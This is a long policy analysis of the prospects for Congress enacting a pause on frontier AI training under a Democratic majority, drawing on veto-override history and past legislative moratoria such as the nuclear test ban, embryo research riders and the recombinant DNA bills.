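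If Democrats ended the filibuster, they could at least force Trump to veto a pause publicly, which might help them in the 2028 campaign. But they would lose a protection they will want the next time they are in the minority, so they would probably end it only for an issue more of them care about.

Congress can also avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which lets tax and spending bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. But the rules of reconciliation would almost certainly exclude a halt to private AI training, because they bar provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. Trump could also veto a reconciliation bill.

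### Committees and Democratic leaders

The two bills start with a narrow base of support. Casar, Yassamin Ansari and Ro Khanna, who back the House bill, are Democrats, and Bernie Sanders is an independent. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office names only Sanders and Casar, and Roll Call's report on the bill's introduction mentioned no Republican backer.

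From January, Democrats will chair every committee. Fox 5 DC's *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?* (2026) explains that chairs decide which bills get hearings and which amendments a committee considers, and that the majority gets about two thirds of committee staff and money. Bills often die in committee, but a pause bill could avoid that if the new chairs wanted to advance it.

Robert Garcia of California is in line to chair House Oversight, which now has the Casar bill. After the election he told the administration to "LAWYER UP", as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported, so he will probably spend much of his time on investigations. Ansari sits on the committee's subcommittee for cybersecurity and information technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. She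 could press for a hearing there, but she does not chair the subcommittee.

In the Senate, Maria Cantwell would normally replace Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, as chair of the Commerce Committee, which has the Sanders bill. She seems quite likely to hold a hearing on a pause, but she would probably rather send a regulatory bill to the floor.

A reintroduced bill might also go to other committees. Saxena reported that Jay Obernolte and Trahan split a 269-page draft into 11 bills because it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The Sanders-Casar bill creates a department, a licensing system and new crimes, so several committee chairs could claim jurisdiction over part of it. A short bill that only stopped training would be easier to keep in one committee.

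Hakeem Jeffries will have the most control over whether the House votes on a pause. His party nominated him for speaker by 251 votes to 11, so he does not depend on the Progressive Caucus to keep his job. When asked about AI in September, he cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing, Roll Call reported. He supports stricter limits on chip exports. He has said the new majority will focus on affordability and accountability, according to Reuters.

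Jeffries might still allow a vote on a pause. With 41 votes to spare, he could excuse members from competitive districts from supporting it. A House vote would also please the left of the party with little political risk, because everyone would expect the bill to fail in the Senate or be vetoed. If he refused, supporters could use a discharge petition, which forces a floor vote once 218 members sign it, but they would need most Democrats to sign against their leaders' wishes.

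Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Such a committee would draw more attention to AI, but select committees usually investigate and recommend, leaving the permanent committees to send bills to the floor.

Chuck Schumer has spent more time on AI than most congressional leaders. In 2023 he organized nine closed-door forums with executives, researchers and civil society groups to prepare for legislation. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law afterward. For 2027 he has promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's handling of chip exports.

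Lau and colleagues reported that Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the leadership on December 1, had backed a joint committee on AI. He had also taken a harder line than Schumer on OpenAI's Astra model. Democrats chose Schumer, but a secret ballot on who leads the party is weak evidence of their views on AI. Neither man has endorsed the Sanders bill.

### Republicans who back binding rules

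Josh Hawley is probably the Republican senator most willing to confront AI companies. At a hearing on September 30, he said that companies should be legally responsible when they recklessly build AI agents that cause serious harm, such as crashing a hospital's emergency room, according to MeriTalk. He also wants prosecutors to be able to charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes but don't take reasonable precautions. Hawley is not up for re-election until 2030, so he can risk annoying Trump.

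But Hawley's proposals would let companies keep training AI models and make them pay for damage. He said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and he complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world". He also rejected the antitrust exemption that AI executives want so that they can slow down together. A mandatory halt, which Hawley has not proposed, would avoid that objection because the companies would not have to agree with one another.

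Even Hawley's testing bill with Richard Blumenthal has attracted few Republicans. In June 2026 its cosponsors came from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee, and one of the 28 members of the Commerce Committee was a cosponsor, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a floor vote in September, after the summer's breaches, and did not get one. At the September 30 hearing, Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said that the United States had to stay competitive in AI, a view closer to the usual Republican position than Hawley's.

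In the House, Celeste Maloy has gone furthest toward a pause. She backs the SAFE AI draft, which would let a federal office limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but she has not called for using that power to stop growth. Nathaniel Moran supports letting the government order AI shutdowns after an incident. He will co-chair the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership in the field.

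Obernolte, a computer engineer who chairs the House task force on AI, is much further from supporting a pause. He said that regulation must keep up with the technology "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. He hopes his FRONTIER Act will keep the United States the global leader in AI. His bill allows the suspension of a single dangerous model, so he could vote for that, but halting the whole industry would defeat one of his stated aims.

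In mid-September, ten House members asked House leaders to take up AI safety legislation immediately, warning that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists three Republicans among them: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The group asked for oversight, security and transparency, but did not mention stopping development.

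Fitzpatrick will probably not be in the House in January. Democrats beat four Republican incumbents in Pennsylvania and won all of the state's competitive districts, which almost certainly include his. That leaves Maloy, Moran, Obernolte and Franklin. Even if all four voted to override a veto of a pause, which none has suggested doing, supporters would still need 27 more House Republicans.

The midterms had a similar effect in the Senate. Democrats took the seats of Susan Collins in Maine and Thom Tillis in North Carolina, both of whom had broken with Trump on important votes. The remaining Republicans come mostly from safer states and have more reason to fear a primary challenger backed by Trump than a Democrat in a general election.

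### What the 99 to 1 vote showed

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. The House version also covered local laws and rules on automated decision systems, according to the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. Senators were voting on whether states could keep regulating AI, so the result doesn't show whether they think Congress should stop AI development.

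The lopsided vote also makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. The ban was part of Trump's budget bill, which the House had passed by 215 votes to 214. Cruz championed it in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. After his compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed, she offered an amendment to remove the ban. Cruz saw that he had lost and voted for the amendment himself. Tillis cast the only vote against it.

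It was also an easy way for Republicans to disagree with the White House, because Trump still got his bill. The Senate passed the rest of it 51 to 50 the same day, the House agreed 218 to 214 on July 3, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to GovInfo (2026). Republicans who helped override a veto would be defeating Trump on the only question before them.

Still, the vote showed that Republican senators will oppose the AI industry when a popular principle is at stake. Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and many conservatives wanted states to be able to protect children online. In November 2025, as supporters tried to revive the ban, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) released a letter that cited laws from Republican Utah as well as Democratic California. A pause that left state laws alone would not give these Republicans the same reason to object, but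 they would need a separate reason to vote for it.

### How often Congress overrides vetoes

From 1789 through 2025, presidents returned about 1,530 bills to Congress with vetoes. Congress overrode 112 of the vetoes, or about 7%. From 2009 through 2025 it overrode two of 37, on a 2016 law letting the families of September 11 victims sue Saudi Arabia and on the defense bill that Trump vetoed in December 2020.

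Both had overwhelming support before the president acted. The House overrode Trump's veto of the defense bill by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, margins only slightly smaller than those on first passage. Congress had also passed a defense bill every year for almost six decades, and members had that routine to defend. Most of Trump's other first-term vetoes blocked resolutions that had passed by much smaller margins, on matters such as arms sales to Saudi Arabia and his border emergency.

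Trump's two vetoes of December 2025 are a better test of Republican loyalty. One bill would have helped pay for a water pipeline in Colorado, and the other concerned tribal land in Florida. Both had passed without recorded opposition, but most House Republicans then voted to sustain the vetoes. Only 35 voted to override on the pipeline bill and 24 on the tribal land bill.

With 259 Democrats in the House, 35 Republicans would be enough to override a veto, while 24 would not. But the pipeline was a local project that cost little and had no organized opponents. A Republican who voted for a pause would defy Trump on an issue he cares about, oppose one of the country's largest industries, and have to answer the argument about China.

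The Congress of 2007 and 2008 is the one most like the next Congress. Republicans had lost both chambers in 2006, largely because of an unpopular war, and George W. Bush had two years left in office. He vetoed 11 bills in those two years, and Congress overrode four of the vetoes, an unusually high rate. The four were a water projects bill, two versions of a farm bill, and a Medicare bill that spared doctors a pay cut. All of them sent federal money to constituents of members of both parties.

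Democrats did worse on policies that Bush had made a matter of principle. They could not override his veto of a timetable for withdrawing from Iraq. They also fell 13 House votes short of overriding his veto of a bill to expand a children's health insurance program, although 44 House Republicans voted with them. Democrats have more seats now, so 44 Republicans would be more than enough. But the program was popular and gave families a visible benefit, whereas the drawbacks of a pause would come before its benefits.

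Trump has sometimes given in before a veto fight. In August 2017 he signed sanctions on Russia that he called "seriously flawed", after they had passed 98 to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House. In November 2025 he dropped his months-long opposition to a bill releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Four House Republicans had joined Democrats in signing a discharge petition to force a vote, and many more were about to vote for the bill. The House passed it 427 to 1.

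Convincing Trump that Congress would override his veto may be a more realistic way to enact a pause than an actual override. Supporters would need enough Republicans to make him expect to lose, but those Republicans would not have to be eager to fight him. Supporters would still need close to two thirds of each chamber. The Epstein bill also shows how unusual the circumstances have to be, since Republican voters wanted the files released and no industry stood to lose money.

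### How much time Congress has

The Sanders and Casar bills will almost certainly die on January 3, 2027, since the House plans to leave for the year on December 17, according to Power Orlando's *Election 2026* (2026). Reintroduced versions will get new numbers and start over in committee.

A committee vote on a pause before the summer of 2027 would be fast. Members of a new Congress first have to elect leaders, fill committees and hire staff, and new chairs will want hearings before they write a bill. The administration's AI task force is also due to report in February, and Republicans who want to wait will be able to cite its work.

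The autumn of 2027 is the best ordinary opportunity. Committee chairs will have held their hearings by then, and Congress will be working on spending for the fiscal year that starts on October 1 and on the annual defense bill, which usually passes in December. Presidential candidates will already be campaigning, but most members will not yet be busy with their own races.

In 2028, the House will probably meet less often, especially in August and October. Party leaders will choose votes that help their candidates, and the Los Angeles Times reported that AI should be an increasingly prominent issue in the presidential race. Leaders could therefore hold a vote on a pause that never becomes law. Democrats might prefer to campaign on Trump's veto, and Republicans would have little reason to give them a victory before the election.

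Trump's influence over Republican members should weaken during 2028. Most congressional candidates must file to run in their primaries between December 2027 and June 2028, and nearly all the primaries will be over by September. After that, Trump can no longer threaten most incumbents with a primary challenger.

The weeks after the November 2028 election could be a poor time to compromise on a pause, because neither side would hurry without a sense of emergency. If a Democrat had just won the presidency, supporters could wait until January 20, 2029 and send the bill to a president more likely to sign it. If Vance or another Republican had won, Republicans would not want to start the new presidency with a fight over AI.

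Overriding a veto would also take time. Congress sent Trump the defense bill on December 11, 2020, he vetoed it on December 23, and the Senate completed the override on January 1, 2021. On the same timetable in 2028, the override would come a day after the year ended. To be safe, Congress would have to send Trump a pause bill by late November and stay in session to receive the veto.

### When a rider can get past a reluctant president

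A president has to sign or veto a whole bill. In 1996 Congress gave the president the power to cancel individual items, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later. If a pause were part of a bill that Trump badly wanted, he would have to decide whether blocking the pause was worth losing the rest of the bill.

Attaching a rider to a larger bill tends to work when both parties' leaders have agreed to it and the president dislikes it but doesn't consider it a central issue. In December 2025, Trump signed a defense bill that limited his freedom to withdraw American troops from Europe. Members of both parties supported the limits, and signing gave him the rest of the bill. The push to add stricter chip controls to this year's defense bill also has the support of both parties' House leaders, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries.

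A pause has no such agreement behind it. The defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans could block it until Democrats removed the pause. The Pentagon also relies on frontier AI companies, so the armed services committees would probably object. Even if the pause stayed in, Trump could veto the bill. He vetoed a defense bill in 2020, partly because Congress would not repeal the law that shields internet companies from liability for what users post.

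Spending bills give Democrats another chance to pass a pause. NPR noted that Congress has to pass 12 of them each year to fund the government. The new majority will decide what goes into the first drafts. But Republicans still control the measure needed to keep the government open past December 2026, so Democrats will have to wait for a later deadline.

The usual spending rider only limits what agencies may do with federal money, so a pause would have to be written into the spending bill as a separate legal command. House and Senate rules discourage such provisions, but Congress often gets around those rules and has passed moratoria as riders before.

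If Trump refused to sign, parts of the government could shut down. He accepted a 35-day shutdown in the winter of 2018–19 while trying to get money for a border wall. Democrats have also struggled to win policy concessions through shutdowns. In the autumn of 2025, Senate Democrats blocked government funding for 43 days in an attempt to extend health insurance subsidies, until several of them gave in without getting the extension.

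The Democrats' priorities for 2027 still include restoring those subsidies and blocking some of Trump's tariffs. A pause would have to compete with them for a place in any deal. It would have a better chance as a short halt with a fixed end date, in a bill that also gave Trump something he wanted, such as national AI standards that override state laws. Many of the Democrats who favor a pause would find that concession hard to accept.

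## Moratoria that Congress has enacted

Congress has stopped or suspended work on a new technology at least seven times since 1971, and presidents signed four of those laws despite opposing the halt. Congress never had to override a veto. But all seven measures cut off federal money or restrained a federal agency, and none ordered private companies to stop developing a technology with their own money, as a pause on frontier AI would.

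| What Congress stopped | Vote | Vehicle | President's position | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner funding (1971) | House 215–204, Senate 51–46 | Temporary spending resolution | Nixon opposed the halt | Permanent |
| Anti-satellite tests against objects in space (1985) | House 229–193 | Year-end spending bill | Reagan opposed the halt | Until 1988 |
| Nuclear tests (1992) | House 224–151, Senate 68–26 | Energy and water spending bill | George H. W. Bush opposed the halt | No tests since |
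| Federal funding of embryo research (1996) | House 371–42, Senate 82–8 (whole bill) | Temporary spending bill | Clinton wanted to fund some of the research | Renewed every year |
| Total Information Awareness (2003) | House 407–15, Senate 95–0 (whole bill) | Defense spending bill | George W. Bush opposed the halt | Permanent, but parts continued elsewhere |
| Federal review of heritable embryo editing (2015) | House 316–113, Senate 65–33 (whole bill) | Year-end spending bill | Obama's White House also opposed such editing for the time being | Renewed every year |
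| A central bank digital currency (2026) | House 358–32, Senate 85–5 (whole bill) | Housing bill | Trump supported the ban but refused to sign the bill | Until the end of 2030 |

The votes marked "whole bill" are weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because members were also voting on hundreds of other provisions. The votes on the airliner and the weapons tests are better evidence, because members voted on the halt itself.

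### The supersonic airliner

By 1971 the federal government was paying most of the cost of developing a Boeing supersonic airliner to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. Critics objected to the cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. In 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to end the funding, but the House wanted to continue it. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023), the outgoing Congress settled the dispute by extending the funding only until the end of March 1971, so the new Congress had to decide within three months whether to continue it.

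The House turned against the supersonic project on March 18. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* noted that the House's earlier support had been the administration's main means of keeping the project alive. The House had just begun recording how each member voted on amendments, which made it harder for members to support an unpopular project quietly.

Time's *How the SST Died* reports that President Richard Nixon personally lobbied senators, telephoning one wavering Republican and writing to another, Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, that he was canceling the closure of a naval shipyard on her state's border. An amendment to restore the money still failed by 46 votes to 51, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*. In *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon (1971) called the result "distressing and disappointing"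 and feared that it could look like a retreat from America's tradition of technological leadership. Republicans now make much the same objection to an AI pause.

Nixon signed the spending resolution six days later. A veto would have blocked the Transportation Department's other temporary funding without providing any money for the airliner. In May the House voted 201 to 195 to revive the project, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37, as Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported. The Senate then voted to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in the project.

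This case shows that Congress will give up a prestigious technology while foreign rivals continue. But stopping a federal project is easier than pausing frontier AI development. A federal project stops when its money runs out, so either chamber can end it by refusing to fund it, whatever the president wants. An AI pause would require Congress to enact a law.

Boeing could still have built the airliner with its own money but chose not to. The main limit on private supersonic flight came later from an agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, which in 1973 banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land to protect people from sonic booms. The agency did not propose lifting the ban until July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

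### Research that continued elsewhere

Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research program to detect terrorist plots by searching large collections of personal data, such as travel and financial records. It became public in 2002 and alarmed members of both parties, partly because its director was John Poindexter, a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. In February 2003 Congress restricted the program and demanded a report on it. The White House later asked the Senate to drop a provision in the defense spending bill that would end the program's funding, but Congress kept the provision, and George W. Bush signed the bill that September.

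Congress closed the office and ended the program, but it let agencies keep using some of the program's tools for foreign intelligence. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of the work had moved, under new names, to a research office at the National Security Agency.

The Dickey-Wicker amendment shows more clearly how a funding ban affects private research. Sponsored by House Republicans Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, it has barred the federal health department since January 1996 from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos. President Bill Clinton had already ruled out federal money for creating embryos for research, but he was willing to fund work on embryos left over from fertility treatment, which the amendment also stopped. The amendment passed in a temporary spending bill that kept agencies open after two government shutdowns,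 and vetoing the bill would have risked another.

Research continued despite the amendment. In 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells. The biotechnology company Geron helped pay for the work, which Thomson did in a separate laboratory to keep it apart from his federal grants. The health department's lawyers then concluded that the government could fund research on such cells as long as private money had paid for destroying the embryos. A federal appeals court accepted a similar reading of the amendment in 2011.

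A similar ban on federal funding for AI would achieve even less. Embryo researchers relied heavily on government grants, so many had to change their plans or find other money. Frontier AI companies instead pay for their training runs with private investment and their own revenue.

The amendment has lasted for three decades mainly because Congress starts each year's spending bill from the previous one, so it stays in unless members fight to remove it. A pause in an annual spending bill would gain some of the same protection, but only after it had passed once.

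### Weapons tests that depended on a rival's restraint

In September 1985 an American fighter jet fired a missile that destroyed an old satellite in orbit. The Air Force wanted more tests, but in December Congress barred it from spending money to test the missile against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested a dedicated anti-satellite weapon after October 3, 1985. The House had voted for the ban that summer. The Republican Senate resisted, but its negotiators accepted the ban in the year-end spending bill. President Reagan wanted the tests but signed the bill because it funded much of the government.

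Congress renewed the ban twice. The Air Force canceled the weapon in 1988 after years of delays and rising costs, and Congress then let the ban lapse, less than three years after it began.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1992 stopped all American tests until July 1993, then allowed up to 15 before a permanent ban began on September 30, 1996. It had a similar condition, under which the ban would end if any foreign state tested a nuclear weapon after that date. According to the text in the Congressional Record, even this measure restricted federal spending, allowing money for a test only if the test met the new rules.

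India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, so the legal ban no longer applies. But the United States has still not tested, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes how successive presidents kept the moratorium as a policy. In October 2025, Trump ordered new tests. In March 2026, a State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026).

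The halt in nuclear testing has lasted partly because tests take a long time to prepare. The government's target for preparing an underground test is 24 to 36 months. An AI company that kept its staff and chips could restart training in days, so a president who opposed a pause could undo it much faster once the law allowed.

Supporters of an AI pause could copy the condition by proposing a law that stops frontier training immediately but ends the halt if a Chinese company trains a model stronger than the best American one. Such a law would count as a pause because it would take effect without anyone's permission. It would also partly answer the objection about China, since American companies could resume training if they lost their lead.

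The condition would be harder to apply to AI, though. Seismic stations around the world can detect most underground nuclear explosions, but a government can't easily tell from outside how capable an unreleased model is. A president who disliked the pause could end it by announcing that China had caught up, if the law let him make that judgment.

Russia and France had already suspended their nuclear tests, which also helped supporters of the 1992 American moratorium. The United States had carried out far more tests than any other country, 1,054 by its own count, and had better computers for simulating explosions. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has argued that new American tests would let Russia and China resume theirs and catch up. The moratorium therefore protected the American lead in nuclear weapons. A pause on AI development would reduce the American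 lead in AI if it bound only American companies.

### Why Bush signed the test moratorium

The 1992 law is the best precedent for a president signing a halt he opposed. The House had repeatedly approved limits on nuclear testing, but they always failed in the Senate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Senate passed the moratorium on August 3, 1992, with 17 Republicans joining 51 Democrats. The White House had threatened a veto, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the measure "irresponsible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

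Congress probably could not have overridden a veto by President George H. W. Bush. The House approved the final version on September 24 by 224 votes to 151, which was 26 votes short of the 250 needed for an override with the same number voting.

Bush signed the moratorium because Democrats had put it in a spending bill that also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, an $8 billion particle accelerator under construction in Texas, which he needed to win in November. His administration had already protested when a committee proposed $166 million less for the project than he wanted, according to a statement kept by The American Presidency Project. A senior Republican told reporters that the White House had abruptly reversed its position on the day of the House vote because the collider made a veto politically untenable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons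 Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*.

Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, welcomed the collider money, called the nuclear test limits "highly objectionable" and promised to seek a new law allowing more tests. He lost the election before he could do so, and Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993. Congress canceled the collider the same year, within 13 months of Bush accepting a lasting halt to testing in exchange for its funding.

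The case shows that a president can quickly drop a veto threat, and that supporters of a halt do not always need two thirds of both chambers if they can offer him something he wants more than he wants to stop them. The mild terms also helped. Bush was accepting a nine-month break, with tests allowed afterward and the permanent ban four years away, and he could tell himself that he would reverse it if he won. A fixed six-month AI pause would give Trump a similar excuse, but the open-ended Sanders-Casar pause would not.

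It is hard to identify anything that would persuade Trump to sign a pause, as the collider did for Bush. Bush signed a month before he faced voters, but Trump can't run again. In 2026 Trump made clear that, in return for signing a popular housing bill, he wanted Congress to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote and photo identification to cast a ballot. Few Democrats would agree to that act in exchange for a pause on AI.

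Trump might accept a pause as part of a deal to help his party's candidate in 2028 or to get a national AI standard. But Bush had less to lose by giving in on the short halt to weapons tests in 1992, because it did not threaten a large private industry or the stock market. The 1992 precedent is a good reason not to treat Trump's opposition as final, though it only modestly raises the chance that he would sign a pause he opposes.

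### The digital currency ban of 2026

In July 2026, after several failed attempts, Congress also enacted a moratorium on a central bank digital currency, a digital form of the dollar that the Federal Reserve would issue and the public could use. According to *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026), the ban runs through December 31, 2030, and the Federal Reserve would still need approval from Congress to issue the currency after that.

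Duke University's *The CBDC Conspiracy Theory That Became Law* (2026) traces the ban's route to enactment, which shows how much work it can take to find a bill that can carry a measure into law. The House passed a ban in 2024 and again in July 2025. Supporters then expected to put it in the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it. In April 2026 House Republicans attached it to a bill renewing a foreign surveillance program, but the Senate rejected that. Supporters finally succeeded by attaching it to a housing bill that both parties wanted.

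Trump had promised since January 2024 never to allow a digital dollar, and he banned federal work on one three days into his second term. He refused to sign the housing bill only in protest over the SAVE America Act. It became law at midnight on July 10 because he did not veto it within ten days, as NPR's *Largest housing affordability bill in decades becomes law without Trump's signature* (2026) reported. *Trump allows landmark housing bill to become law without his signature* notes that a veto could have hurt Republicans before the midterms, when housing costs were among voters' main concerns. Only 32 House members and five senators voted against the bill, so Congress would also have had enough votes to override a veto.

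A pause could become law the same way, even if Trump never endorsed it. But the popular bill that carried it would probably need margins about as large, and many Republicans would vote against the bill because of the pause.

The digital currency ban was also much easier politically than a pause on frontier AI would be. Nobody in the government was preparing to issue a digital dollar, so nobody lost a job because of the ban. The crypto industry wanted it because a public digital dollar would compete with privately issued ones, and banks feared losing deposits. A pause on frontier AI would stop work that some of the country's most valuable companies are already doing.

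The supporters' bargaining tactics are more relevant. A group of House Republicans threatened to block the housing bill unless it contained a permanent ban. They did not get one, but the temporary ban survived. Members of the Progressive Caucus could make a similar threat in 2027, since they probably have enough votes to deny their party a majority. The threat would work best on bills that Republicans opposed, but Trump would probably veto those.

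The ban may also be easy to avoid. Its definition covers only currencies recorded on a distributed ledger, the kind of shared database that crypto uses, so the Federal Reserve could apparently still issue a digital dollar on an ordinary central database. An AI pause defined by a compute threshold could leave a similar gap.

### How a spending rider can reach private companies

A rider can stop private work if companies need a federal agency's approval to do it. Congress used this method in December 2015, after Chinese scientists reported the first attempt to edit the genes of human embryos.

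Anyone in the United States who wants to test an experimental treatment on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial can usually begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. The 2015 rider, sponsored by Representative Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, bars the FDA from acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic change. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never begin and the trial can't lawfully start, even if a company pays for all of it.

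The rider has kept such treatments out of American clinics for more than a decade, although some of the work has moved abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy after a procedure that replaced faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. His team transferred the embryo in Mexico to avoid the American restrictions. The rider leaves private laboratory research on edited embryos legal as long as nobody tries to start a pregnancy.

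Congress used the same method on a much larger industry, offshore oil. From 1981, annual riders barred the Interior Department from spending money to lease certain coastal waters to oil companies, and they eventually covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. Even wealthy companies could not drill without a lease. Congress let the riders lapse in September 2008, after gasoline had passed $4 a gallon. An AI pause that depended on annual renewal could end just as suddenly if voters blamed it for a weak economy.

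No federal agency currently has to approve a frontier training run, so there is nothing for an AI rider to block. Congress would first have to create a licensing system. Once it had, a single sentence in a spending bill could stop the agency from processing applications. The effect would depend on how the licensing law worked:

- If companies needed approval before training, the rider would stop all new runs and would count as a pause.
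- If they needed approval only before release, as under the MONITOR Act, it would keep new models off the market but let training continue.
- If they could proceed unless an official intervened, as under the FRONTIER Act, it would disable the regulator and leave companies freer than before.

Congress has little time to do this before the end of 2028. It would have to enact a law requiring approval before training, probably in 2027, and then pass the rider in a later spending bill. Trump would have to accept each one or have his veto overridden. Companies that expected the rider would also have a strong reason to oppose the approval law.

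### Direct bans on private activity

Congress can ban private activity directly and has done so many times. The closest precedent for a halt to private development is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which President Harry Truman supported and the House passed by 265 votes to 79. The act made the government the sole owner of nuclear fuel and of the facilities that produced it in quantity, so companies could not develop nuclear power. Congress ended that monopoly in 1954 and let companies own reactors under license.

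For eight years, federal law kept private companies out of nuclear technology, one of the most important technologies of the period. But the government had paid for almost all nuclear development during the war, so few private investors had anything to lose. Congress also wanted the technology to advance under public control, and American nuclear weapons became far more powerful during those years.

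Congress has also banned private technologies that no legitimate business needed. A 1990 law made it a crime to develop biological weapons, punishable by up to life in prison. The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 banned guns that could pass through a metal detector undetected, although nobody was selling one yet. Gun groups accepted the final version because it did not affect existing firearms. A ban on superintelligence alone could have the same political advantage, since it would not affect existing AI products.

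When Congress has banned products already on sale, the industry has usually been small or had an alternative. In 1976 Congress ordered an end to the manufacture of PCBs, toxic chemicals used in electrical equipment. Monsanto was the only major American producer, and it was already preparing to stop. The ban was in the Toxic Substances Control Act, and it worked much better than the part of the act that left decisions to an agency, which struggled to restrict asbestos.

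A recent case is more encouraging for supporters of a pause. In November 2025, Trump signed the spending bill that ended the 43-day government shutdown. The bill also banned most intoxicating hemp products, a market that industry groups valued at about $28 billion, and gave companies a year to comply. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky tried to remove the ban, but the Senate voted 76 to 24 against him. So Congress can ban the products of a sizable private industry in a bill members feel they must pass. But Mitch McConnell, a powerful Republican on the spending committee, championed the hemp ban, and hemp companies had far less money and influence than AI companies have.

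The 2026 housing law also contains a direct ban. From January 7, 2027, investors that control at least 350 single-family homes generally can't buy more. Haas and colleagues report that violators could face a penalty of $1 million or three times the purchase price, whichever is greater. According to NPR, Republicans were skeptical of the idea until Trump backed it, so his support can make a restriction on business acceptable to them. But the investors can keep the homes they own, and large investors hold only about 3% of the single-family rental market.

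The law against TikTok comes closest to a ban on a major technology company's product. In April 2024, Congress gave the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell it or lose access to American app stores. The measure passed in a package with military aid to Ukraine and Israel, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, and President Joe Biden signed it. Many members who would normally hesitate to ban a popular app voted for this ban because they feared Chinese control of the app, whereas fear of China helps AI companies argue against a pause.

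The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law two days before its deadline. Trump took office the day after the deadline and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He extended that instruction several times while his administration negotiated a sale, and TikTok kept operating throughout. A deal for its American business closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline Congress had set.

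## Moratoria that Congress refused or left to others

Congress has found it much harder to restrict private research than to cut off federal money. Bills to control genetic engineering in the 1970s, and to ban human cloning from 1997 on, would have bound private laboratories, but both efforts failed even though the presidents of the time wanted some kind of law. When work on a disputed technology stopped, scientists or funding agencies often stopped it without waiting for Congress.

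### The genetic engineering bills of 1977 and 1978

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe would escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines. At first these bound only researchers who took NIH money, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), so private companies could legally ignore them.

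Members of Congress tried to close this gap. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists 16 measures from 1977 and 1978, all sponsored by Democrats. Some would only have set up a study commission, while others would have licensed research or punished violations with fines and prison. One was a two-year interim measure that would have extended the NIH safety rules to all public and private work, as Zimmerman explained in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for the House subcommittee handling the bill.

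Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that federal legislation on recombinant DNA would come, with only its breadth and strictness in question. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, likewise recalls that people were debating what a law would say and took its passage for granted. A House committee approved a bill in March 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, but Congress enacted none of the proposed bills.

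The bills to regulate recombinant DNA research failed mainly because the danger seemed to shrink while Congress debated them. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reported in 1977 that several scientists who had first raised the alarm now thought the research was safe and were lobbying against the strictest provisions. That June, 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter opposing a bill by Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. In September 1978 the company Genentech announced that it had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin, which gave members a benefit to weigh against the risk.

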